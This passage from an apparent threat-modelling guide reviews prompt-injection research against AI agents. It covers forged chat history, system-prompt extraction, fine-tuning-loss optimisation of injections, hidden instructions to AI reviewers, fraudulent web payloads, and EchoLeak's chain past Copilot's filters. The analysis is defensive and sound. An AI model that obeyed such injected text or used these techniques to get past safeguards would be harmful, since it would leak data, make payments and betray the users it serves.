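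Tool names may be less important than they seem. The AgentDojo notes stated the attacker's goal in ordinary language, and the agent used its list of tools to work out which ones to call. An attacker who knows the tools can spell out the calls in order, and AgentDojo supplies the correct sequence for each goal so that researchers can write such attacks. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, used AgentDojo's "tool knowledge" attack as the first stage of a three-stage test. The last stage added knowledge of the defence, feedback and ten rounds of revision all at once, so its extra successes can't be attributed to knowledge alone.

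Knowing a tool's name is of little use to an attacker if the agent doesn't have that tool readily available. Agent Security Bench builds the attacker's tool into every step. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues instead let the agent choose from the full tool list, which still included the attacker's tool, the agent rarely picked it, and the attack success rate against undefended GPT-4o fell from 73.6% to 9.25%.

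Every version of the AgentDojo attack relied on advance knowledge of the user's request, because the benchmark used the correct solution to each task to decide where to put the note. A real attacker has to predict what the agent will read. The request can also determine which goals the attacker can achieve. One defence that Debenedetti and colleagues tested makes the model pick the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, and then withholds the rest. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, but in 17% of the test cases the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attacker's. An attacker who expects a member of the heating company's staff to ask the assistant to forward a message knows that it will have its email tool, and can choose a goal that needs no other tool.

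Format matters partly because it determines where the attacker's text appears. In AgentDojo, injections near the end of a tool's output worked best, with an average success rate of up to 70%. An attacker who knew that the software sorted results by date or alphabetically could choose a date or title that put their text last. But AgentDojo doesn't let the attacker choose the position, so the late injections may also have belonged to easier tasks.

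### Reconnaissance

Reconnaissance is the stage in which an attacker learns about the system before the main attack. They can read public documents, experiment on a copy of the system or question the target itself. Only the last is likely to leave traces in the target's logs.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, automated this stage. Their language-model agent, called the researcher, looked for weaknesses in Claude Code and Codex, two agents that write code and run commands. In these tests, both ran on MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead of their makers' own models. The researcher had information about which combination of agent and model it was attacking, but no access to the model's internals, the private instructions or the safety logic. Its access to other information differed between the three sets of tests.

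| Tests | How the attack arrives | What the researcher could see | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | Three to seven messages from the user | The category of harm and the harmful request | The benchmark's own attack |
| AgentDyn | Text inserted into tool results | The user's task, the attacker's goal, the tools and a snapshot of the data | The correct tool calls and the rule for judging success |
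| DTap | Either of these routes, or content planted in the working data | The task, the system prompt, the tools, the attacker's goal and the injection channel | The starting data, server secrets and the benchmark's own attack |

The system prompt in the DTap row seems to conflict with the statement that private instructions stayed hidden. "Private instructions" may refer only to those built into Claude Code and Codex. Either way, this attacker knew much more than a typical outsider, since it had the user's exact task in AgentDyn and DTap.

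In each round, the researcher wrote down a hypothesis about why the agent might fail and the evidence that would refute it. It then designed an attack to test the hypothesis, ran the attack in a sealed environment and read the record of the agent's actions. One hypothesis was that the agent would accept a claim of ownership without proof. Evidence that the agent checked ownership would have refuted this, but eight tests confirmed the hypothesis and none refuted it.

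The researcher kept a hypothesis as an established weakness only if it had at least three confirmations, at least one successful attack, and a score of at least 0.6. The score was (c + 1)/(n + 2), where c is the number of confirmations and n the number of conclusive tests. Three confirmations and one refutation score 0.67, but a second refutation lowers the score to 0.57. These rules made it harder for one lucky success to count as an established weakness.

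Across 18 combinations of tests, model and agent, the researcher confirmed 117 weaknesses, which Mao and colleagues sorted into eight families. The largest family, with 29 weaknesses, consists of false claims of authorisation. The second largest, with 23, consists of harmful jobs split into steps that each look innocent. In one case, six routine edits to a configuration file together removed a security check. The researcher never saw the safety logic, but with each weakness it confirmed, it learned from the agent's behaviour about a check that the agent failed to make.

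Mao and colleagues then froze the list of weaknesses and allowed one attack on each new test case, with no feedback or retries. The average success rate was 47.0%, compared with 32.8% for the best rival search method. Attacks that the benchmarks' creators had already published averaged about 37% without any search, and did slightly better than the researcher's on DTap. The researcher's advantage over the published attacks was clearest on AgentDyn, the only one of the three sets made up entirely of indirect injections. Its attacks there succeeded in 25.0% of cases against Claude Code and 20.2% against Codex, compared with 10.7% and 5.4% for the published attacks.

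The search took an average of 68 trial attacks for each combination, few enough for someone to run on their own installation without contacting the target. But the researcher had full records of the agent's actions, which a person sending messages to someone else's agent wouldn't get. The agents also ran without the usual requests for human approval. Mao and colleagues tested the effect of removing parts of the search, such as the written refutation criteria, but those tests don't show how much the visible tool list or user task contributed.

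Weaknesses found on one model often worked on another. In AgentHazard, these transferred weaknesses kept on average 88% of the success rate of weaknesses found on the target itself, but results varied widely between models. Weaknesses found on MiniMax succeeded in only 43% of cases against Kimi, compared with 71% for those found on Kimi, while weaknesses found on DeepSeek worked better on MiniMax than MiniMax's own. Moving between Claude Code and Codex lowered the success rate by six to nine points. A company that changes its model therefore can't assume that what an attacker learned about the old one is now useless.

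Repairing the weaknesses had a larger effect. Mao and colleagues added checks for each family of weaknesses, such as verifying authorisation before a privileged action, and the attack success rate in AgentHazard fell by 41 points to about 35%. They tested the repairs by replaying attacks designed beforehand, so an attacker who repeated the reconnaissance on the repaired system might succeed more often.

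### Keeping the system prompt secret

A company can reasonably keep its system prompt secret. The prompt may list tools, describe internal procedures and explain when the assistant should refuse, which would save an attacker some work. Keeping it secret also takes little effort. Whether secrecy counts as a defence depends on how long the prompt stays secret and what an attacker could do with it.

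A system prompt may not stay secret for long. The assistant has to read the prompt to follow it, so any reply could reveal part of it. Vassilev and colleagues cite an extraction experiment that confirms this. The company may also never learn that the prompt has leaked, whereas a stolen password sometimes shows up as a strange login. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography, designers should assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except its key. A system prompt would make a poor key because it can leak through replies without the company noticing.

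An attacker may not need to know the system prompt. The plainest AgentDojo note contained nothing from it and still succeeded in 45.8% of cases. The most obviously useful fact in the prompt was the user's name, and using the correct name brought no detectable gain. In AgentDyn, the researcher could not see the system prompt, yet the resulting attacks succeeded against Codex about four times as often as the published ones.

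Real system prompts can contain facts more useful to an attacker than a name. The heating company's prompt, for example, might allow the assistant to change a delivery address if the message quotes an approval from the regional office. An attacker who reads this learns what to forge, and forged authorisation was the most common kind of weakness Mao and colleagues found. Hiding the sentence would make the forgery harder, but the underlying fault is that the assistant accepts an approval quoted in a message without checking it. If the ordering software looked up the approval in the company's own records, knowing the rule would help the attacker very little.

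The company should treat secrecy as a way to delay an attacker and write the system prompt assuming it will leak. The prompt should not contain passwords, discount codes or access keys. The developers could include a distinctive but meaningless phrase and search outgoing replies for it, which would catch some clumsy extraction attempts, but not a paraphrase or a translation. In the threat model, the system-prompt entry for an anonymous customer might read "assume known after sustained use of the chat window", and the entry for the former employee might read "known as of the day they left".

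## Chat windows, programming interfaces and uploaded files

An attacker who knows the heating company's system prompt word for word still needs a channel that reaches the assistant. A channel's name is little guide to the threat it poses, so a threat model should cover seven questions about each channel.

| Question | Why the answer matters | Answer for the company's chat window |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write to it? | Sets the number of possible attackers | Anyone who opens the website |
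| How much of the content do they control? | Limits what the text can contain and how persuasive it can be | All of their own messages and, one would hope, nothing else |
| What makes the system read it? | Affects the chance that the text reaches the model | The visitor presses "send" |
| How many attempts can they make? | Many weak attempts can add up to a likely success | As many as the company allows |
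| What feedback returns? | Lets the attacker improve the next attempt | Every reply, within seconds |
| How long does the text stay? | Text that stays can take effect later, in someone else's session | Until the conversation ends, unless the assistant saves it |
| Can the company identify the author? | Makes limits per person possible and deters some attackers | Only if the visitor has logged in |

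A threat model can be wrong if it describes only what appears on the screen. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 plugins that website owners use to add a chatbot. Four of the plugins exposed the owner's system prompt in plain text. The most widely used one also sent the visitor's browser the arguments and raw results of the chatbot's tool calls. The chat window didn't display them, but anyone who inspected the network traffic could read them. Visitors to those sites therefore had much better feedback than the owners probably realised.

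### What a programming interface adds

A programming interface, or API, lets a program send requests to a model directly. Besides messages and replies, it often accepts and returns other data. Model providers offer APIs to developers, and an attacker can usually open an account too. This account doesn't give access to the heating company's assistant, because its requests go to the provider's model without the company's prompt, tools or data. But the attacker can use it to practise attacks on the same model. NIST's term "query access" would cover both this account and the company's chat window.

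Some interfaces let the caller change the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token. With the randomness turned down, the same input gives nearly the same reply each time, so the attacker can more easily tell whether a new wording made a difference. If the company's assistant uses different settings, the practice results will only roughly apply to it.

Token probabilities are more valuable. Suppose an attacker wants the model to give a particular reply, and has one injection that produces it once in 10,000 attempts and another that produces it once in 1,000. In a chat window, both will look like failures for a long time. An interface that returns probabilities shows at once that the second is ten times better. The usual measure is the loss,

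L = −Σ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

where x is the input and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply the attacker wants. A lower loss means that the model is more likely to give that reply. An attacker can change one token of the injection at a time and keep each change that lowers the loss. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, write that providers have recently made this harder by returning few of the probabilities or none.

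### Forged conversation history

Many interfaces also let the caller supply the earlier turns of the conversation, because the model keeps nothing from one reply to the next. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) describes how the application combines the stored history H(t) and the current prompt P(t) into a single context, C(t) = A(H(t), P(t)). The model then computes its reply from that context alone, r(t) = M(C(t)). Someone who can write to H(t) can therefore make up the model's earlier replies as well as their own messages.

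This is harmless when a developer does it in their own application. It becomes a vulnerability when the application stores the history in the visitor's browser and accepts whatever the browser sends back. The page may show only a text box, but a visitor can edit the request before it leaves their computer. They can change a refusal into an agreement or insert a message that appears to come from the developer. The model has no other record of the conversation to check against.

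Eight of the 17 plugins, running on about 8,000 websites, accepted conversation history from the browser without checking it. Seven of the eight accepted forged system messages as well as forged replies. None showed the forgeries in the website owner's dashboard, so an owner checking there for an attack would have seen an ordinary conversation.

Kaya and colleagues then built a simulated shop chatbot to measure how much forging messages helps an attacker. They placed adversarial instructions in a forged system message, a forged assistant reply or an ordinary user message. The table gives the success rates for the five OpenAI models they tested, under a system prompt that told the chatbot to refuse unrelated tasks. Each rate is based on 50 runs.

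| Attacker's goal | Forged system message | Forged assistant reply | Ordinary user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | 60% | 26% | 0% |
| Write computer code | 62% | 22% | 0% |
| Send a malicious link through a notification tool | 40% | 34% | 0% |

OpenAI trains its models to give system messages more authority than user messages, and the last column suggests that this training worked. An attacker can bypass it by forging a message that appears to have the higher authority. The protection also varies between providers. When the instruction came in an ordinary user message, three Gemini models sent the malicious link in all 30 runs, and three Anthropic models did so in 12 of 30. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are unlikely to hold for current ones.

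Kaya and colleagues also tried to extract the system prompts of 300 live chatbots that used the most popular plugin. A plain request succeeded on 1% of them, a forged system message on 56% and a forged assistant reply on 55%. These figures probably overstate the effect of forging, because the forged messages contained detailed instructions that the plain request lacked. The simulated chatbot gives a fairer comparison because its user messages also contained the adversarial instructions.

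Forged history can also defeat a rule that depends on what happened earlier in the conversation. Amit (2026), in *From Recon to Free Flights*, describes a fictional travel-booking agent that books a flight only if the conversation contains a successful payment. An attacker learns this rule by asking the agent about its procedures, then tries to insert a fake payment result into the conversation. Amit recommends that the booking software check the payment records itself.

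An application can prevent forgery by keeping the history on its own server or by attaching a digital signature that the browser can't produce. The signature should cover the whole conversation in order, since signing each message separately would still let a visitor delete or rearrange genuine ones. Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw to the eight developers in October 2024, and the most popular plugin moved its history to the server by December. The developer of another plugin replied that some customers' workflows rely on editing messages. That plugin still accepts forged history but now logs a warning.

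A weaker version of the attack remains possible even if the company moves the history to the server. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) considers an attacker who can write only in the text box and knows nothing about the model. This attacker types a message formatted like a series of earlier turns, hoping the model will treat them as real. The company should therefore record forged history and imitated history separately in its threat model, because a signature stops only forged history.

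### A fine-tuning interface as a source of knowledge

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on one's own examples. Some providers offer it as a service. The customer uploads pairs of inputs and desired outputs, and the provider reports the loss as training proceeds. Labunets and colleagues used this loss in place of the token probabilities that providers had stopped returning. They submitted an injection as the input and the attacker's preferred reply as the output, and set the learning rate, which controls how much training changes the model, so close to zero that the model barely changed. The reported loss then approximated how likely the original model was to give that reply.

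Labunets and colleagues started with 40 indirect injections from PurpleLlama, a public set of security tests. They surrounded each one with 40 extra tokens and searched for the tokens that made it most effective. In each of 45 rounds, one fine-tuning job found the best position to change, and another tested 1,000 versions, each with a different token in that position. Google's service returned the losses in shuffled order, but the order was the same for every set of a given size. They worked out the order approximately by submitting increasingly garbled examples, whose losses should rise in a predictable sequence.

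They ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses to find out how much the losses contributed. The table shows the average success rates over the 40 test cases.

| Model | Original injections | Search with random numbers | Search with reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

One summary line in the paper gives 63.5% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the results table and the discussion both give 65.3%. The reported losses added about 21 points for each model. The rest of the improvement, slightly under half, came from trying many variations and keeping the best-scoring one for each case. This selection somewhat inflates the results of both searches, since luck will have raised some of the winning scores.

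Using the losses made less difference when the injections were transferred to a newer model. Injections optimised on Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded on Gemini 2.0 Flash in 89.0% of cases, compared with 85.5% for those from the random search, a difference within the reported variation.

The fine-tuning service gave the attacker knowledge but no access to a victim. The training examples went only to the attacker's own job, and the finished injection still had to reach someone else's assistant, for instance in an email or a web page. Labunets and colleagues call this gray-box access because the interface returns a loss, but it would belong under knowledge in the heating company's threat model. The company couldn't have closed the service or detected its use. Labunets and colleagues say that their jobs looked the same as legitimate ones, so even Google would have had difficulty detecting them.

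Labunets and colleagues told Google about the attack on 18 November 2024. In early April 2025, Google raised the minimum learning rate and required at least four examples in each batch, so that a reported loss no longer corresponded to a single input. Android Authority reported that Google had issued a general statement about its defences without addressing the technique. Restrictions like these can also hinder developers, who sometimes need low learning rates for ordinary training.

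The service that Labunets and colleagues attacked no longer offers fine-tuning. Its last model that supported fine-tuning was retired in May 2025, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*. Google still offers fine-tuning on Vertex AI, its platform for businesses, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* gives an example with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Labunets and colleagues couldn't re-check the limits on Vertex AI in April 2025, so their work doesn't show whether the attack would succeed there now. OpenAI stopped accepting new organisations on its self-serve fine-tuning platform in May 2026 and has since tightened the rules for existing ones. A threat model that lists fine-tuning as a source of knowledge should therefore name the provider and give a date.

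### The same file, uploaded by different people

The person who uploads a file to the assistant may not have written it. Suppose an installer prepares an invoice for a warranty repair and adds a line in white text telling the assistant to note on the customer's record that the company has approved the repair. Someone looking at the page sees nothing unusual, but the software extracts the text without its colour and passes the line to the model. The installer can upload the invoice through the chat window, or send it to the company and wait for an employee to upload it in good faith.

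| Question | The installer uploads the invoice | A member of staff uploads it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of injection | Direct | Indirect |
| What makes the assistant read it? | The installer's own action | The staff member's decision to use the assistant |
| Who writes the request that goes with it? | The installer | The staff member, so the installer has to guess it |
| How many attempts? | As many as the chat window allows | Probably one for each invoice |
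| What feedback? | The assistant's reply | None, until the company pays or complains |
| How long does the text stay? | As long as the record, if the assistant adds the file to it | The same |
| Whose name is in the upload log? | The installer's, if they logged in | The staff member's |

The file, its author and the author's goal are the same in both columns. A policy for "malicious PDFs" would treat the two cases alike, but limiting uploads per customer would help only in the first. In the second, the log would point investigators to the victim.

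In the same way, hidden text in a CV can be either a direct or an indirect injection. The applicant in David C's example makes an indirect injection because the employer runs the scoring tool. If a job site let applicants upload a CV and see their own score, the same hidden line would be a direct injection, and the applicant could revise it until the score rose. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) mentions that applicants have hidden white text in real CVs, but doesn't estimate how many.

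### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Hidden instructions in research manuscripts are better documented. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a public archive of preprints. Lin searched for typical phrases on 7 July and found 18 such papers, one more than the newspaper had. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three listed strengths the model should praise and trivial weaknesses it could mention.

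Lin found no examples on four other preprint sites or in published journal papers, but treats 18 as a lower bound. Authors could include the hidden text in the version they submit for review, which the public never sees, and remove it before posting the paper. The search would also have missed hidden text with unfamiliar wording. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview published more than a year later, still uses the count of 18.

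Some people have defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who break a ban on using AI. Lin finds this hard to believe because every instruction favoured the author. A trap could just as well be an instruction to review a different paper.

Tests of the instructions have given mixed results. In *Publish to Perish* (2025), Collu and co-authors tried one of the instructions found in the preprints, which asked for a positive review with no negatives. The model's review was positive but still mentioned negatives. The model had already rated the paper very highly without the hidden text, so the researchers couldn't show that the instruction had any effect. A study of attacks on AI reviewers would overstate the attacks' success if it counted every favourable review without making this comparison.

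Lin found that hidden instructions made no difference when the person using the model explicitly asked for criticism. But Lin also cites a December 2024 experiment, *Are we there yet?*, in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes large differences between models, some of which remain highly vulnerable. An author can't predict the result without knowing both which model the reviewer uses and what the reviewer will ask it.

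The overview also describes an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised their AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points. The rewritten papers contain no instructions for the model, so this would not count as prompt injection under the definition used here, and a filter that looks for hidden commands would not detect it.

A manuscript can affect an AI review only if someone gives it to a model. When the reviewer is human, that depends on the reviewer's habits and the journal's rules. Lin cites a survey in which 46% of the top 100 medical journals prohibited AI in peer review and another 32% allowed limited use. But starting with its 2026 meeting, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence produces an AI review of every submission to its large research conference, so an author who submits there can be sure that a model will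 read the paper. These AI reviews give no scores and accompany human ones, which limits what the author could gain by manipulating them.

Researchers disagree about what to call an injection in an uploaded document. Lin classes the hidden instructions as indirect. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, class all injections in user-supplied documents as direct, including those in a forwarded email. They are right to distrust every such document, since the software generally can't verify where a file came from. But in one of their examples, a user asks the model to summarise an email that contains an order to transfer $500. If a stranger wrote the email, the user is the victim, and the injection is indirect under the definition used here.

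The label can obscure how many attempts the attacker gets. Zhang and colleagues allow unlimited queries and let the attacker see the responses. These conditions fit the installer who uploads an invoice through the chat window, but not a manuscript's author, who submits once and may wait weeks for a review. In their tests on documents, fixed injections made Claude Haiku 4.5 call the attacker's chosen tool in 17.9% of cases. When automated attackers could refine the text against the model, the worst-case rate was 98.2%. The manuscript's author could try to refine an injection the same way on their own account, but would have to guess the reviewer's model and request.

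## Published web pages and incoming messages

Many people who could attack the heating company's assistant will never open its chat window. One attacker can publish a page about boiler fault codes with a hidden instruction to AI systems, then wait for the assistant to find it in a search. Another can email a similar instruction to a clerk in accounts whose mailbox the assistant can read. Both injections are indirect, but the two channels give an attacker different opportunities.

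| | A published page or comment | A message to a chosen person |
|---|---|---|
| Write control | The whole page for a site's owner, a few lines for someone who comments | The whole message, within what the mail system accepts |
| Targeting | Whoever looks up the subject | One named person, whose job and likely requests the sender can research |
| Chance that a given system reads it | Usually very small | Fairly high if the assistant works through the mailbox |
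| Number of readers | Potentially thousands of agents at different companies | One for each message |
| Feedback | The owner's server log shows visits; a commenter sees almost nothing | None, unless the assistant replies or contacts an address that the sender controls |

A web page carrying injected instructions can work for the attacker even if almost every agent ignores them. If 10,000 agents open the page and 1 in 500 obeys, the attacker has about 20 victims but can't choose who they are. That would suit an attacker who wants small payments from anybody, but one who wants a particular company's price list has to get text in front of that company's assistant, and would do better to send an email.

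A site's owner can also revise the page after seeing which automated visitors came, and can serve those visitors a different version from the one people see. An employee who checks a suspicious page in an ordinary browser may therefore find nothing wrong.

### Owning a site and posting a comment

The owner of a site controls its layout, metadata and any hidden text. A customer who reviews a product there can only submit text, which the site will usually strip of code and may limit in length. The review appears alongside other people's, and a moderator may delete it.

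Some attacks need a lot of space. *TopicAttack* describes an attack text that includes an invented conversation of five exchanges, which wouldn't fit in a short review field. The attack succeeded in 92% of 900 test cases against Qwen2-7B, a small open model trained with a defence called SecAlign, while none of five simpler attacks exceeded 1.4%. But it succeeded in only 0.44% of cases against Llama 3 8B with the same defence, so extra room doesn't guarantee a better result.

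An attacker who fully controls a page may not need an injection. For example, a criminal who controls a shop's checkout page can collect the card numbers visitors type there without hijacking anyone's agent. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to earlier tests that let the attacker change anything on the page. Their benchmark runs working copies of GitLab, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and of a forum like Reddit. The attacker can write posts, comments or fault reports, but can't change the layout, create pop-ups or edit what other users wrote.

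WASP has 12 attacker goals on GitLab, such as deleting the user's project or adding the attacker as an owner, and nine on the forum. It pairs each goal with two ordinary tasks and two ways of writing the injection, which gives 84 security cases (*Heads of Security*, 2026). The benchmark records separately whether the agent strayed from the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Attacks partly succeeded in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the agent (*When Bots Take the Bait*, 2026). The agents completed the attacker's goal much less often, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security by incompetence". This protection would shrink as agents became more capable, unless they also became harder to divert.

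WASP sets strict limits on which content the attacker controls, but its other assumptions favour the attacker. It sends the agent straight to the page with the injection, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would come across one. One version of the injected text also repeats the user's request, which someone commenting on a public site would seldom know, though a second version leaves the request out.

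In another respect, the original test may have underestimated the danger. *WASP*'s GitLab tasks include posting a fixed comment on a fault report, and *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can post the comment without reading the report, which contains the injection. The revised test makes the comment's wording depend on whether the report mentions critical data loss, so the agent has to read it. *ceLLMate* (2025) objects that *WASP*'s fixed attacks seldom achieve their goals and so do little to test a defence.

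*WAInjectBench* (2025), a comparison of attacks on web agents, uses the label "black-box" for both WASP and an attack that inserts a new element into the page's code, although only the second requires control over how the page is built.

### Injections on live websites

On the public web, site owners seem to write far more injections than commenters do. Khodayari and colleagues attributed 78.4% of the injections they confirmed to the site's own content, 20.1% to material that others contributed, such as job adverts, and 1.4% to comments and similar posts. The 1.4% figure may be too low for the web as a whole because most of their data came from Common Crawl, a public web archive that, as Google notes, leaves out most social media.

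Injections were also rare. Khodayari and colleagues found them on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, or about eight per million. They searched for 3,963 known phrases and checked the matches by hand, so they would have missed any injection that used none of them.

Most of the injections were not meant to steal anything, and only 13, on ten sites, were meant to obtain secret data. Of the rest, 8,469 were meant to make AI systems produce random or corrupted output, 4,093 to stop them from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 to expose automated visitors. These categories overlap. About half of all the injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends ahead of the page and which an agent's software may never pass to the model.

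Khodayari and colleagues then ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models given plain text followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials. When the software kept the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. An agent with tools might behave differently from a model writing a summary, but these results suggest that the typical injection on the web is weak.

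Google's search of Common Crawl came to a similar conclusion. Google matched known phrases, used Gemini to judge their purpose, and had people review the results. Most of the injections it found were pranks, search-engine promotion, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to keep AI agents away. The few meant to steal data were unsophisticated, and the example Google shows is a site author's experiment. Google reports a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026 but gives no counts, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

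An instruction written for AI agents may be meant to protect them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, begins its report on web injections by telling AI agents not to follow the commands quoted below. A scanner that counts phrases could easily count that page as an injection.

In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a post published by the security company Forcepoint on 22 April 2026, Sewani describes ten examples from live sites. One gives the link and steps for a $5,000 PayPal payment, another directs agents to a donation page, and a third contains a command to delete files. Others look like jokes or advertising, such as an instruction to write a poem about corn and another to credit a blogger and repeat the word "cows". A request for a secret API key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest, so it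 may be part of a puzzle.

Nine of the ten injections are in code comments, metadata or hidden elements, where visitors who post comments normally can't write, so the sites' owners or people who had broken into the sites probably wrote them. Sewani concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but the post doesn't document any agent carrying one out.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns with a clearer criminal purpose. The first used hidden text and metadata on a fake software documentation page to tell AI agents that buying a $3 licence would fix an error. The page offered payment by card or cryptocurrency transfer. The second imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for models to treat the fake site as official. Both campaigns filled their pages with keywords to raise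 their search rankings.

Zscaler tested the pages on 26 models in a sandbox, using an agent that could browse and make simulated payments without a spending limit. Four models paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama. In the DeBank test, no model accepted the fake site when the real one was available for comparison. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the agent had other web sources but not the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the agent had no other source. These results show that the text could work on some current models once they had read it, but Zscaler's tests didn't measure how many agents found the pages.

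Zscaler calls its sandbox results "measurable real-world impact", which overstates them. The criminals' cryptocurrency wallet had received larger payments than the page requested, and Zscaler suggests that these may have come from earlier attacks. The page also tried to sell the licence to human developers, so even a payment of the right size wouldn't prove that an agent had made it. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated incident database entry dated 3 July, nevertheless describes the campaigns as "resulting in financial losses".

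*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported on 13 August that criminals are developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents, which suggests that they expect to profit from it. Such tools could make attempts cheaper and more frequent, but their development doesn't show that any agent has followed injected instructions.

The web searches and company reports examined pages, so they could not show what visiting agents did. They are good evidence that people are attempting prompt injection, but offer little evidence of whether the attempts succeed often or rarely. A company might never notice a successful attack, such as one that made its assistant pay $3 for a useless licence.

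### EchoLeak

The best-documented attack by message is EchoLeak, which exploits a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Labs' account.

The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about their work. Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal material, and the model follows the instructions by putting confidential details from that material into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software tries to load the image, which sends the details to the attacker's server.

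This took several steps because Microsoft had put safeguards in the way.

| Safeguard | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier looked for injections in incoming text | The email read like a business request to its human recipient |
| A filter removed outside links from answers | The filter missed one way of writing a link |
| A link sends nothing until someone clicks it | The chat window loaded images automatically |
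| A browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch an outside address on request |

The sender therefore had to know a lot about Copilot but very little about the victim. The weaknesses were in Microsoft's product, so someone could in principle have studied them in their own copy and used the results against any customer. The sender also needed the email address of an employee at the victim's company and some reason to think the employee used Copilot. The sender couldn't put questions to the victim's Copilot or see its answers. The only feedback would have been the request arriving at the sender's server, and by then the attack had succeeded.

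People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim didn't have to open a link or an attachment, but the victim did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), both official severity records say that the attack required no user interaction, though Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database 7.5. "No interaction" is fair in the sense that the victim did nothing wrong, but a threat model should still record the question as a condition of the attack.

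Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip the relevant kinds of links and images from incoming content, and reported options to limit Copilot's use of outside communications. These measures make it harder to get data out, but they wouldn't by themselves prevent an email from distorting a summary, because outsiders can still send text that the model will read. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside email separate from internal documents in the model's input, which would make Copilot somewhat less useful.

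Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used EchoLeak against a customer. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from an AI product in real use, but its advance over an earlier attack was that the victim didn't have to click a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the earlier attack, which used a Copilot flaw found in February 2024. An email made the assistant collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link, which the victim then had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

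A later demonstration, ShadowLeak, used an email to attack ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. The tool visited the attacker's web address from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring on the user's computer could miss the leak. The heating company's assistant would be an easier target than either product because an attacker who controlled it could send data out by email, without needing an image or a web request.

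### Emails with feedback

EchoLeak shows that email attacks can work, but we can't tell from one case how hard they are. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a contest built around a simulated email assistant. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, each an email intended to make the assistant send a specified message to a specified address.

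In the first phase, the defences failed to detect about 180,000 of the emails that reached the assistant's input, and 7,200 of these (4%) made it use its email tool. Only about 3,000 got both the address and the content right, less than 1% of the 371,000 submissions. The defences detected another 183,000 emails, of which 34,000 (19%) triggered the tool. Participants seem to have faced a trade-off, since wording plain enough to make the model use the tool was often detected.

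The participants were much better informed than an ordinary stranger with an email account. They knew how the emails were selected and how the defences worked, though not the system prompt or the exact name of the tool. They couldn't read the assistant's replies, but after every submission they learned which stages their email had passed. All of them had the same information, so the contest can't show how much the feedback helped.

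Teams that eventually beat the text classifier made an average of 89 submissions first, and teams that beat a language model acting as judge made an average of 506. These averages exclude the teams that never succeeded, and a few very persistent teams may have raised them. Even so, an attacker could not send the heating company's accounts clerk 500 trial emails and get a report on each one.

An attacker can refine an injection on one system and send only the finished version to the target. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from the contest, unchanged, on models that the participants had never attacked. The emails succeeded in 58% of cases against GPT-4o and 22.8% against GPT-5. They also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new emails from a list of techniques that had worked in the contest. With no feedback or revision, 90 of these emails succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. Both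 tests left out the contest's detection defences, so the rates are for the models alone.

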